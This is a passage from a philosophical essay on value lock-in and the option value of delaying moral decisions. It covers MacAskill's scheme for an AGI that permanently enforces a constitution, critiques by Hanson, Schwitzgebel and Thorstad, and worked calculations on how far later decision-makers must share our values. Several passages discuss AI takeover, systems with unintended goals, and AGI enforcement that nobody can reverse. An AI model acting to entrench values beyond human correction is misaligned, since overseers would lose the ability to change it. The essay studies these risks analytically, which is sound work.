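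MacAskill condenses the main mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in* into four steps. He imagines a single dominant power, such as a country, a company or a world government, that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It could do the following:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, the rulers could build all military and police robots to obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal ones, and refer disputes to the AGI.
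3. Store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places, so that a single attack or accident can't destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working systems, which learn and change, still have the goal they started with.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Constitutions and scriptures last partly because people can copy a text without changing it, but each generation of judges and priests interprets the text in its own way. The main difference with an AGI is that the founders could preserve an interpreter along with the text.

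Preserving a chosen goal depends on giving it to the original AGI correctly, and AI developers can't yet reliably give a system exactly the goals they intend. If the original's goal differs slightly from the intended one, every copy will have the same fault, and checking the copies against the original won't find it. The arrangement could still be permanent, but it would preserve a goal that nobody chose.

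The fourth step may also be harder than it sounds. An AGI reloaded after ten thousand years in storage would know nothing about the current world and would have to learn about it from the systems it was inspecting. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, argues that agents who care about outcomes have a strong incentive to protect their goals from change, but that this seems very difficult in complicated systems, especially chaotic ones. He doesn't know how likely even a superintelligent civilization is to succeed.

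A country could set up such a system without dominating the world, and its values would persist if it kept a share of global power. Two countries could also bind each other by treaty, provided each could inspect the other's military and police systems closely enough to know what those systems would obey. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret it. The parties would then be unable to make a change they wanted, unlike a contented ruler, who could make changes but doesn't want to.

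### Immortality, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill describes three other ways in which people's current values could persist. The simplest is for those people to stay alive. He imagines Stalin being able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or to train an AGI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped aging would similarly help a ruler, and it would give even one with no ideology a selfish reason to stay in power.

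People could also design their successors. MacAskill expects that most of the beings people create after AGI will be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose population was designed to be loyal would not need secret police. The same technology could also lock in values in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents who made sure their children shared their morals would end it.

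Finally, people might alter themselves. A religious believer could choose a faith that no evidence would shake, and a party loyalist could prove their devotion by making it permanent. MacAskill expects that the pressure to do this could spread beyond extremists, since a community might expect its members to make their disgust at some forbidden opinion permanent. Some preferences would last because the people who held them would want to keep them. Someone who wants to obey a teacher, and also wants to go on wanting to, has no motive to undo the change.

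Values might also become fixed without a dictator or anyone intending it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model how a population's norms develop when people use AI frequently. They find that value lock-in is a prominent risk when the AI's alignment doesn't adapt as people's values change. Their result comes from mathematical analysis and simulation, so it shows what would follow from certain assumptions but can't establish how long real norms would stay fixed.

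### How likely permanence is

MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be to fall by about a third this century, as measured by variance, which is how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. He attributes most of the fall to things other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity. His estimate is consistent with a one in three chance that this century settles everything, but also with a much higher chance that it settles some things and leaves others open.

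MacAskill's estimate of a third is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. He cites Metaculus, a forecasting site, which at the time put the chance of AGI at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. But these forecasts cover only the arrival of the technology, and people would still have to use it to fix their values. His estimate also includes lasting effects that have little to do with values, such as who ends up owning which stars, so it isn't the chance that a particular settlement would last.

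MacAskill points to history to show that people would want to use the technology. Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In England, Mary I burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and punished people who stayed away from Anglican services. These examples are good evidence that rulers try to entrench their beliefs. But Mary's religious settlement barely outlasted her, so the English example is also evidence of how easily such attempts used to fail. MacAskill's case depends on the claim that technology will remove the causes of such failures.

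In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that removing death would not be enough to make values permanent. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values well before they die. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep altering it and it still decays.

These examples show that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values, but they are less effective against the four-step scheme, which doesn't rely on long life alone. A city can't consult an exact copy of its founders when its council drifts, and it has no police force built to prevent the drift. Software decays largely because the machines and programs around it change, while an archived copy remains exactly as it was. Karnofsky describes how digital societies could use such copies for error correction, by keeping several copies of anything important and restoring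 any that changed. Hanson answers that there are good reasons to doubt that an AGI's values could be kept separate from everything else it learns. If its values are bound up with its knowledge, it may not be possible to freeze the values while the knowledge grows.

Hanson also doubts that any one power will take over the world. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate is Bostrom's, in which a single AI system improves itself so fast that it soon surpasses everyone else combined, and he thinks this unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would probably meet competing alien civilizations in about a billion years. This last point hardly matters for the option-value argument, since a mistake that lasted a billion years would count as permanent for its purposes.

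Competition on Earth is a more serious problem for the lock-in story. Karnofsky agrees that technology seems less likely to end competition than death or famine, but he suggests some ways it might. A country that developed advanced AI even a few months before its rivals might quickly gain a scientific lead equivalent to several centuries. Rival powers might divide up the galaxy and agree to leave each other alone. Settlements in space might also be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever claimed a star system first could keep it indefinitely.

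Readers of MacAskill's summary on LessWrong, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, raised two further objections. One argued that groups able to redesign themselves would outcompete groups that had frozen their values. Another thought that settlers in different star systems would drift apart, because no signal can travel between them faster than light. The second objection is a problem for a single culture spread across the galaxy, but it is weaker against settlers who carry exact copies of an enforcing AGI, since each copy would already contain the constitution.

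Even if competition continues, values may not stay open. Hanson describes a second route to stable values, in which societies compete for so long that the values best suited to winning become the most common. Karnofsky imagines the galaxy filling up with the most ambitious and aggressive beings, who do little except strive for resources. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, but later people might be unable to choose anything else. Premise 2 requires both that a settlement made today would last and that the question would otherwise stay open. Hanson's doubts about a takeover weaken the first claim, and his account of competition weakens the second.

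### Whether the effects wash out

A different group of critics argues that almost nothing people do now will make a predictable difference to the very distant future. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad distinguishes two versions of this worry. In the first, rapid diminution, large and lasting effects are so improbable that they add little to an action's expected value. In the second, washing out, an action may well have large effects, but people can't tell whether they are more likely to be good or bad, so the possible benefits and harms mostly cancel out in the expected value. For example, the Roman sack of Carthage certainly shaped the modern world, but it is still hard to say whether it did so for the better.

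Thorstad supports the first version with research on how long the effects of historical events last. The United States bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam heavily. Half a century later, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

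These findings concern people and wealth, and values may behave differently. Several of the lasting effects that researchers report involve norms and attitudes. The introduction of the plough may have strengthened the division of labor between men and women, and the African slave trade may have reduced trust in the places it hit hardest. Thorstad notes that such findings are few and that other researchers dispute many of them. Still, they suggest that evidence about people and wealth is a poor guide to whether a moral code will survive.

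Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that even a tiny risk of losing an effect makes its loss almost certain if the risk never goes away. Suppose that people lock in good values, and that every million years afterwards there is a 1 percent chance that extinction or something else wipes out the effect. The chance that the effect remains after a billion years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 percent.

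MacAskill replies that the risk may fall over time. A world government that was secure for only ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then use those twenty to prepare for the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last, 27 periods cover more than a billion years. A government with a 99 percent chance of surviving each period has about a 76 percent chance of surviving all 27. At 90 percent per period, the chance is about 6 percent, which is still more than a thousand times Schwitzgebel's figure. Ord's calculation about extinction works the same way, since a risk that keeps shrinking may never add up to a catastrophe.

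The two calculations give such different results because Schwitzgebel assumes a constant risk and MacAskill a falling one. No existing data can show which assumption is right for a society with technology that nobody has built. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers the wash-out objection similarly, by arguing that this century might lock in values, institutions and the distribution of resources. The roulette analogy shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval. But a roulette ball settles because of friction, and the evidence that anything similar will slow history down consists mostly of arguments about future inventions.

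Schwitzgebel gives two other reasons to doubt that government by AI would be permanent. A system too rigid to change might be unable to deal with unforeseen problems, and intelligent, creative descendants probably wouldn't let their ancestors bind them forever. The first reason isn't very reassuring, because a civilization destroyed by its own rigid constitution couldn't correct it. The second is more encouraging, but it assumes that the descendants remain intelligent and creative in the relevant ways, and rulers who could design their successors might prevent that.

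MacAskill also thinks that many people who make the wash-out objection are inconsistent. They often treat an AI takeover as a disaster for the long-term future. But AI systems that took over would probably build a civilization of their own, so anyone who thinks the distant future would be worse as a result already accepts that events this century can affect how good that future is, as well as whether it contains a civilization at all.

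If the effects of every choice eventually faded, the option-value argument would be weaker for two reasons. A mistake would not be permanent, and the benefits of a wiser later choice would fade too, so people would gain less by waiting for it. How long it makes sense to delay therefore depends on how long the chosen values would last. Ten thousand years of reflection is a tiny commitment if the resulting values will guide civilization for a billion years, but it would make no sense if they were likely to last only five hundred.

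### Three questions to ask about a decision

Whether a choice is permanent depends on the particular arrangement, so someone judging a proposed decision can ask who could reverse it, what they would have to give up to do so, and whether they would want to. The answers below assume that the technologies MacAskill describes will work.

| Decision | Who could reverse it? | At what cost? | Would they want to? |
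|---|---|---|---|
| Passing an ordinary law | The next legislature | A vote and some disruption | Often |
| Signing a treaty that AI systems enforce | Perhaps nobody | Defeating the systems that control the police and army | Quite possibly |
| Dividing star systems among the first settlers | The owners, by gift or trade | Giving up most of their wealth | Seldom |
| Designing a population to share its makers' values | The population | Possibly very little | Almost never |

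The last case is the easiest to overlook, because no law or army prevents change. People might keep their values because they have examined them and found them good, or because somebody designed them to be satisfied with whatever they were given, so their contentment is hard to interpret. A better test is whether they would want to reverse the decision if it were wrong. A legislature with a free press and regular elections has some chance of noticing a bad law, but people whose makers have removed their capacity for moral doubt could live under a terrible settlement for a million years and still report that they were happy with it.

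## Testing whether later decision-makers share our values

People whose makers designed them to be satisfied are an extreme case of a general problem. Leaving a choice open passes it to later decision-makers, so its value depends entirely on what they will do with it.

Tomasik makes this objection in a comment under *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*. He imagines paperclip maximizers, a stock example of capable AIs with a goal nobody would want them to have. Before filling the universe with paperclips, they hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead. He remarks that this "isn't exactly reassuring". The machines might satisfy all six premises by their own standards, since they are uncertain about an irreversible choice and have the time to learn and the power to act. They would be right to wait, but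 this would not help anyone who wanted a universe with people in it.

The post is about extinction, and another reader worried that its title would make people think that preserving options never works. Tomasik's comment applies more widely, to any case where the later decision-maker wants something different. He thinks the argument works best when the options kept open are his own, and even then he might lose his ideals or become selfish. Humanity as a whole is a very different agent from him. Tomasik is especially concerned with suffering, and he fears that even after long reflection, people might accept large s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) in return for large benefits, endorse harsh retribution, or care more about free will than about preventing harm. People could make any of these choices without being mistaken by their own standards.

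The option value of leaving a choice to later decision-makers depends on value overlap, the probability that they will aim at the standard we use to judge the outcome. Greater intelligence can't make up for a lack of overlap, since a more intelligent paperclip maximizer would only be better at making paperclips.

### Parallel, orthogonal and opposed values

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a scale for how closely future agents' values match ours. They ask whether preventing extinction does more good than harm, but the scale works for any decision that passes to later people. They compare two sets of preferences about how the world should go. One belongs to whoever holds power in the future, leaving aside what benefits those agents themselves. The other is our reflected preferences, the ones we would hold after an idealized process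 of reflection. The two sets are parallel if future agents want exactly what we would want, and anti-parallel if they see value exactly where we would see disvalue. They are orthogonal if future agents care about things we would be indifferent to, and are indifferent to the things we would care about.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents' values to be somewhere between parallel and orthogonal to ours. Their case for parallel values starts by assuming that future agents will care about moral reflection. If so, those agents should be better placed for it than we are, since they will probably be more intelligent and have more time, and they will inherit whatever philosophy has worked out by then. They may also know things that nobody can know today, such as what life is like for another creature, which experience machines might show them. If reflection tends to lead different people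 to similar conclusions, theirs should resemble the ones we would reach under equally good conditions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that the overlap is hard to estimate.

Later decision-makers could have values unrelated to ours if humanity lost control to AI systems with goals that nobody intended. This could also happen under human control, if moral intuitions depend heavily on where people start and then drift at random. Digital minds might drift especially fast, because they would lack the brain structure that keeps human cultures somewhat alike.

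Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future agents are unlikely to hold values opposed to ours, because there are many things to care about and very few are the exact reverse of what we care about. For example, we might decide after reflection that a certain class of beings should be free. Future agents could easily be indifferent to those beings, but it would be strange if they specifically wanted them to be unfree. Even a paperclip maximizer is not opposed to flourishing life.

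This reasoning is more convincing for machines with arbitrary goals than for our descendants. Human values aren't a random sample of all possible values, and people sometimes hate a thing because their enemies love it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that sadistic, hateful and vengeful preferences exist, but argue that the large majority of human preferences about others are benign. They admit this is hard to quantify.

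Indifference can also do enormous harm. Factory farms exist because people like cheap meat, and hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count both factory farming and slave labor as cases in which the harmful side effects outweighed the benefits to those who caused them. People whose aims are different but not opposed can still disagree about what to do. Conservationists want to protect ecosystems, while some animal advocates want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, so the two groups may disagree about whether to save a particular forest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that such groups have much more to gain from compromise than groups whose aims are opposite.

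### How much overlap waiting requires

In the worked example, fixing settlement A now is worth 68. Waiting safely is worth 84 if the later decision-maker shares our aim and has an accuracy of 0.8. Suppose that a decision-maker with other values would produce an outcome worth 20 by our standard, the same as the wrong settlement. If the probability that the later decision-maker shares our aim is p, waiting is worth 84p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 64p. This is more than 68 only if p is above 0.75.

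If the overlap is 0.5, waiting is worth 52, so its option value compared with fixing A is minus 16. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept in a note that giving future agents a choice can be harmful if they have bad values.

The overlap must be higher if other values would lead to something worse than nothing, such as a civilization that runs on the suffering of beings it ignores. If that outcome is worth minus 50, waiting is worth 84p − 50(1 − p), and the overlap must exceed about 0.88. A 5 percent risk of losing everything during the wait would raise the two thresholds to about 0.81 and 0.91.

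A small chance of opposed values can matter as much as a large chance of orthogonal ones. Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that later decision-makers share our aim and a 15 percent chance that they have orthogonal values worth 20. Waiting is then worth 74.4, which is 6.4 better than fixing A. If the 15 percent is instead split into a 10 percent chance of orthogonal values and a 5 percent chance of opposed values worth minus 100, waiting is worth 68.4, only 0.4 better than fixing A. Brauner and Grosse-Holz may be right that opposed values are fairly unlikely, but deciding whether to wait also requires knowing how unlikely they are and how bad the result would be.

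Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people who are very unsure about morality should often prefer future agents' values to their own unreflected ones, even if the overlap isn't very high. The worked example supports this only weakly, because it contains just two settlements. Someone who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right can expect 60 from picking either one, so waiting still requires an overlap above 0.625. But suppose there are ten settlements, all equally likely to be right, and a later decision-maker who shares our aim would still find the right one 80 percent of the time. Fixing one now is then worth only 28, and waiting is better at any overlap above 0.125. The argument is therefore much stronger for someone who has hardly any idea what a good future would look like than for someone who has narrowed the choice to two.

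Later people may also share only some of our aims. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine that we care only about X, while future agents care equally about X, Y and Z. Leaving the decision to them might still produce more X, because they would be far more knowledgeable and capable. In the worked example, greater knowledge alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose value rises in proportion to the resources devoted to an aim. If later people spent a third of their resources on our aim without any mistakes, and the rest on things worth 20 to us, the outcome would be worth about 47. To reach 68, they would have to get far more out of each unit of resources than a civilization that had already fixed A.

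### What would happen without waiting

These figures compare waiting with fixing A ourselves, which very few people are in a position to do. Suppose instead that if nobody tries to keep the question open, there is a 50% chance that we fix A and a 50% chance that someone else fixes values worth 20 by our standard. The expected value without that effort is then 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 20 = 44. Waiting is still worth 20 + 64p, which equals 44 when the overlap p is 0.375.

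The table gives the overlap that waiting requires under each baseline, assuming no risk of catastrophe.

| Worth of the outcome if later decision-makers have other values | Overlap needed if we would otherwise fix A (baseline 68) | Overlap needed if someone else might fix values worth 20 (baseline 44) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.33 | None |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| −50 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

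If the rival's values are exactly as bad as those of later people who don't share ours, the overlap needed is the original threshold multiplied by the chance that we would be the ones to lock in values. With a one in four chance, the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.19. If we have no chance, any overlap is enough.

Two people can hold identical beliefs about later generations and still disagree about whether to keep the question open. Suppose both put the overlap at 0.5, which makes waiting worth 52. A minister whose government is about to fix settlement A, worth 68, concludes that waiting is a mistake. A dissident trying to stop a regime with values worth 20 concludes that almost any delay is worthwhile. Much of the dispute over the option-value argument has this form. Tomasik compares what humanity would choose with what he would choose, and finds humanity's choice worse. MacAskill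 worries about a small ruling group that keeps its values in place indefinitely, and a choice by humanity looks attractive by comparison.

The right baseline depends on what the person deciding can do. Someone asked to join a campaign against value lock-in should consider who is likely to fix values if the campaign fails. The head of a government or company that could impose its own values has to use the less favorable baseline, and is obviously tempted to overrate both those values and the chance of winning.

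Rivals may all do better by waiting even if they expect to go on disagreeing. For example, three factions might each have an equal chance of fixing their values first, and each might regard either rival's values as worth 20. Racing would then be worth 36 to each. If later decision-makers were equally likely to share any one faction's values, waiting would be worth about 41 to each, because those who choose later make fewer mistakes. An agreement to wait is harder to reach if one faction expects to lose ground. A religion with a shrinking membership may prefer an equal chance of fixing its values today to a vote in three hundred years.

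A commenter in *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique* replies to a similar example, in which future humanity is split into three factions, and points out that the factions would have a lot of room to compromise and trade. If so, waiting would be worth more than 41, because no faction would have to lose everything.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz apply a similar argument about baselines to extinction. In their view, someone who expects human descendants to do more harm than good in space should also consider who might settle space if humanity died out. They guess that our reflected preferences depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so an alien civilization would probably share fewer of them. This gives a pessimist about humanity a reason to be less opposed to its survival.

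Values may also change while people are still reflecting on them, even if nobody locks any in. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson argues that many small local choices tend to move together, and that within a few decades they often add up to changes that are enormously hard to reverse. He thinks that preventing such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

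Slow drift of this kind can greatly reduce the overlap. Suppose later decision-makers start out sharing our aim, with a 1 percent chance each century that they abandon it permanently. The overlap falls below 0.75 after about 2,900 years. After the 10,000 years that MacAskill first proposed for the long reflection, it is about 0.37, slightly too low even under the more favorable baseline. The 1 percent figure is invented, and people might return to an aim they had abandoned, but the calculation shows that the length of the wait affects both how much people learn and how much overlap remains.

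### An investor who expects to change

Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem, in which the later decision-maker is the same person with different preferences. Grenadier and Wang (2006), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an entrepreneur who can pay a fixed cost at any time for a project whose value fluctuates randomly. The entrepreneur can't get the money back, so it makes sense to wait until the project is worth well over its cost, which in typical versions of the model means at least twice as much.

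People tend to be patient about distant choices and impatient about immediate ones. Someone may prefer two apples in 101 days to one in 100 days, but prefer one today to two tomorrow. Grenadier and Wang model such a person as a series of selves, each taking over from the last at a random moment. Each self values payoffs that arrive after its own time at only a fraction, δ, of their usual value. A naive entrepreneur believes that later selves will carry out the present plan, while a sophisticated one knows that they will follow their own preferences.

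If the project pays out all at once, the sophisticated entrepreneur invests earliest, the naive one later and an entrepreneur with consistent preferences last. In one illustration, the consistent entrepreneur holds out for a net gain of 1.88, while the sophisticated one settles for 0.747. The sophisticated entrepreneur invests when the project's value reaches

β / (β − 1) × I, where β = δβ₁ + (1 − δ)β₂.

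β₁ is calculated from the ordinary discount rate, and the larger β₂ from that rate plus the rate at which new selves arrive. If δ is 1, later selves' payoffs count in full and the formula gives the consistent entrepreneur's threshold. As δ falls, β rises and the threshold drops towards the project's cost. Grenadier and Wang compare the entrepreneur's future selves to competitors in a race.

If the project pays out gradually, both inconsistent entrepreneurs instead invest later than the consistent one, because most of the income will go to later selves and the present self cares less about it. But the sophisticated entrepreneur still invests before the naive one.

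That comparison between the sophisticated and the naive entrepreneur carries over to value lock-in. People who foresee that their successors will use a decision differently have less reason to leave it to them than people who assume agreement. In the worked example, someone who assumes complete overlap expects 84 from waiting, while someone who assumes an overlap of 0.6 expects 58.4 and fixes A.

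The other results don't apply here because they depend on impatience. Grenadier and Wang's selves all want the same project to succeed and disagree only about when to pay for it, whereas later generations might disagree about what success is. A settlement of values would bring its benefits gradually over a very long time, and the model's entrepreneur waits longer on such projects only because later benefits count for less. Longtermists refuse to discount later benefits in this way, and without the discount the entrepreneur's preferences are consistent and the extra delay disappears. Changed preferences are also only an obstacle to the present self's plans in the model, but a generation that is unsure of its values has to consider that its successors may have changed their minds for good reasons.

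### Which standard counts

So far, "our standard" has meant whatever we use to judge the outcome. If it means our present values, there is little reason to wait. People already know roughly what they value now, so they have no moral discoveries to wait for, and any later change in values counts against the people who make it. They might still want to learn more facts, such as which animals can feel pain, but they could write their present values into permanent law and leave later experts to apply them.

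Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most people would rather act on the preferences they would have after reflection, but recognize that people differ about what that reflection should involve. Some might want to become far more intelligent and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion, while others would keep most of their current moral intuitions and only learn more about the world. How far people expect later decision-makers to share their values depends on which kind of reflection they prefer. A religious believer who would welcome millions of years of open argument can regard a future run by thoughtful secular people as a possible success, while a believer whose ideal reflection leaves their faith intact will see it as a failure.

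Moral realists can use another standard because, unlike anti-realists, they think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If realism is correct, everyone who sincerely tries to do what is right has the same aim. Aristotle's disagreement with modern people about slavery is then a difference in accuracy, and later people who reject our views may still share our aim. Tomasik's objection would apply only to those who don't care about doing what is right.

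Many later decision-makers could know the moral truth and not be moved by it. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might know the moral facts as well as it knows arithmetic and go on making paperclips. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If no one can, discovering the moral truth would give even a paperclip maximizer some motive to stop.

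If anti-realism is correct, there is no common target of this kind. Later people might reflect sincerely and skilfully and end up wanting something we would never have wanted, without either side being mistaken. The overlap between their values and ours then depends both on whether they reflect sincerely and on whether they reach the conclusions we would have reached.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that later decision-makers sincerely try to work out what is right. For a realist, the overlap is 0.9 and waiting is worth 77.6. For an anti-realist who thinks sincere reflection has a two in three chance of matching our values, the overlap is 0.6 and waiting is worth 58.4. Fixing A is worth 68, so only the realist should wait. Someone who gives the two views equal credence has an overlap of 0.75, which is the break-even point. If they also believe that less is at stake when there are no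 moral facts, the realist's case counts for more and waiting is better.

Moral realism makes it more likely that later generations will share our aims, but it may leave people less confident that those generations will find the right answer, since moral facts could exist and be very hard to discover. Even fully shared aims don't help if later generations' moral judgments are too inaccurate.

An anti-realist can also adopt a more generous standard. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who recommends sympathy for the values of later generations if those values come from reflection. He bases this partly on the benefits of cooperation and partly on a willingness to give up idiosyncratic judgements. Someone who cares more about descendants getting what they want after careful thought than about a particular outcome will, almost by definition, find a high overlap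 between their own values and those of their descendants. But few people would extend this sympathy to descendants who had carefully concluded that they should keep slaves.

### Loss or correction

The commenter in *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique* asks what you should do if two thirds of humanity, after thorough reflection, disagree with your values. You might take this as a reason to be less certain of your values, or even to adopt the majority's to some degree. Tomasik would presumably conclude that you should not have left the decision to them.

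The worked example shows how much these reactions can differ. Suppose later decision-makers choose B. A realist who trusts their motives and their accuracy of 0.8 should treat the choice as evidence for B. The probability that A is right then falls from 60 percent to about 27 percent, and B has an expected worth of about 78. For someone whose reflected preferences have no connection with theirs, the probability stays at 60 percent, so B has an expected worth of 52 and the change from A is a loss of 16. The two differ in how much they think they can learn about the right answer from later people's conclusions, and most of us would fall somewhere in between.

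Later people's opinion of how values have changed is little help, because they will probably approve whether values improved or merely drifted. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that many of our ancestors' moral views disgust us, and that ours would disgust them just as much. By our ancestors' values, history has been a long moral decline. We see it as a series of corrections, but people whose values had merely drifted might see their own history in much the same way.

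How a change in values came about is better evidence of whether to trust it than the change itself. Someone who stops eating meat after visiting a slaughterhouse has learned something about slaughterhouses, while someone who works in one for a year and stops minding the noise may only have learned to ignore it. People today can't know which values their descendants will reach, but they can say which causes of change they would trust. They might accept change that comes from argument or wider experience, and distrust change that comes from propaganda or from the deaths of everyone who disagreed.

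Even this test depends on values. A believer may think that hearing sceptical arguments for years corrupts people as surely as propaganda does, and may therefore judge that sceptical later generations have been corrupted, even if argument alone made them sceptical.

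## Testing whether later decision-makers will judge better

Later people can share our goals and still choose badly. A patient gains nothing by switching to a surgeon who is equally committed to saving her life but no more skilled. In the worked example, even if waiting carries no risk, it is pointless unless later decision-makers have an accuracy above 0.6.

### Reasons to expect improvement

Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences, and better evidence about those consequences would lead them to agree. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Later decision-makers should judge both facts and reasoning better, since they will have longer records to consult and machines to check their arguments.

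In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay of Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will very probably become better at ethical reasoning than any human. Each person might then run billions of simulated reflections to learn what they would think after millions of years of thought from many different starting points.

In a passage that MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, Bostrom compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. If the human brain is so badly suited to philosophy, ten thousand years of unaided debate might achieve little more than a century would, in which case better minds would matter more than more time.

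New facts also help with some moral questions much more than others. Biologists may find out what a hen can feel, but settlements A and B are a harder case. Two people could agree about what everyone wants and how every experience feels, and still disagree about whether the wants or the experiences matter. People will judge a question like that more accurately only if they get better at moral philosophy. The main evidence that they can is that moral views seem to have improved before.

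### Past moral progress as evidence

MacAskill and Ord have both relied on the record of past moral progress, which does look impressive. Over the last few centuries, most of the world has turned against slavery and come to favor democracy, and even most non-democracies pretend to be democratic. Whatever caused these changes might cause more of them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse now think past progress is at best a weak reason to expect people to arrive at the right moral view.

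One problem is that people today would probably approve of past changes in values even if those changes were drift. Suppose the chance of approval is 95 percent if the changes followed good reasons and 90 percent if they were drift. For someone who began by thinking the two equally likely, learning that people approve should raise the probability of good reasons only from 50 percent to about 51.

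*Value evolution*, an essay on LessWrong, takes this to its limit, arguing that no observation could ever support the claim that morals have improved, because a society that agreed some other values were better would already hold them. This goes too far, because people do sometimes think their own era has got worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, might find fault with the last two centuries. Families have shrunk, and if the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people to enjoy its prosperity. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. These examples are open to dispute even by a utilitarian standard, but they make it harder to see history as steady moral progress.

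It would help to know what caused the changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several explanations besides the possibility that people might have reasoned their way to better views. Liberal values may have spread because of which countries happened to industrialize first and which won the Second World War. Liberal values may also suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case these values could lose their advantage once human labor has no economic value. Countries and churches also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the US government pushed hard against it, and in 1890 the church's president had a revelation that it should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

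In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson writes that expert deliberation does not seem to have been a large force in changing values, and he doesn't expect it to become one. Another of his blog posts, *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle*, attributes the big modern changes mainly to random walks and to drift back towards older human habits. He argues that in the past there were many cultures, their values changed slowly, and strong selection weeded out the worse ones. A single world culture has no such correction. Hanson is concerned with whether values help a society survive, which isn't the same as whether they are right, but a random walk is no more likely to lead to moral truth than to good survival habits. He concedes that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt.

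Hanson's doubts create a dilemma for anyone who cites history in defense of the long reflection. If the reflection would resemble the last three thousand years, history is relevant evidence, but much of what drove that history may have had little to do with reasons. If the reflection would be a far more careful debate than any before, his doubts matter less, but past progress is also a weaker guide to how well it would go.

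Another possibility, raised in the EA Forum post *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, is that people in the past often knew they were doing wrong, rather than being mistaken about morality. If many slaveholders understood that slavery was wrong, abolition improved people's behaviour but does not show that their moral judgement improved.

Even a reliable source of progress could stop working. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, but the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do any of these things. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many of the most important remaining questions to involve others who can't speak up for themselves. Designers could build digital minds that never complain about their servitude, and people who never come into existence can't object to having been left out.

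### What a single moral error could cost

How much accuracy matters depends on how much value a mistake would lose. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free and at peace, on a restored Earth with very little animal suffering. They argue that one moral error could still deprive such a world of most of its potential value.

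The inhabitants of a utopia might never notice its moral errors. For example, if people own digital minds as they own software, those minds may be much worse off than they could have been, and they may far outnumber everyone else. If digital minds get the vote instead, they could soon form a majority and control society, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values are what matters. The utopia might also be too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a theory that values scale, a civilization that filled only the Milky Way would have wasted almost all the value it could have created.

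Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They measure value by gambles, so a future has less than half the value of the best one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Many people would refuse to give up the common-sense utopia for that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who would refuse should also think that a moral error in that utopia would lose less value, and so has less reason to wait.

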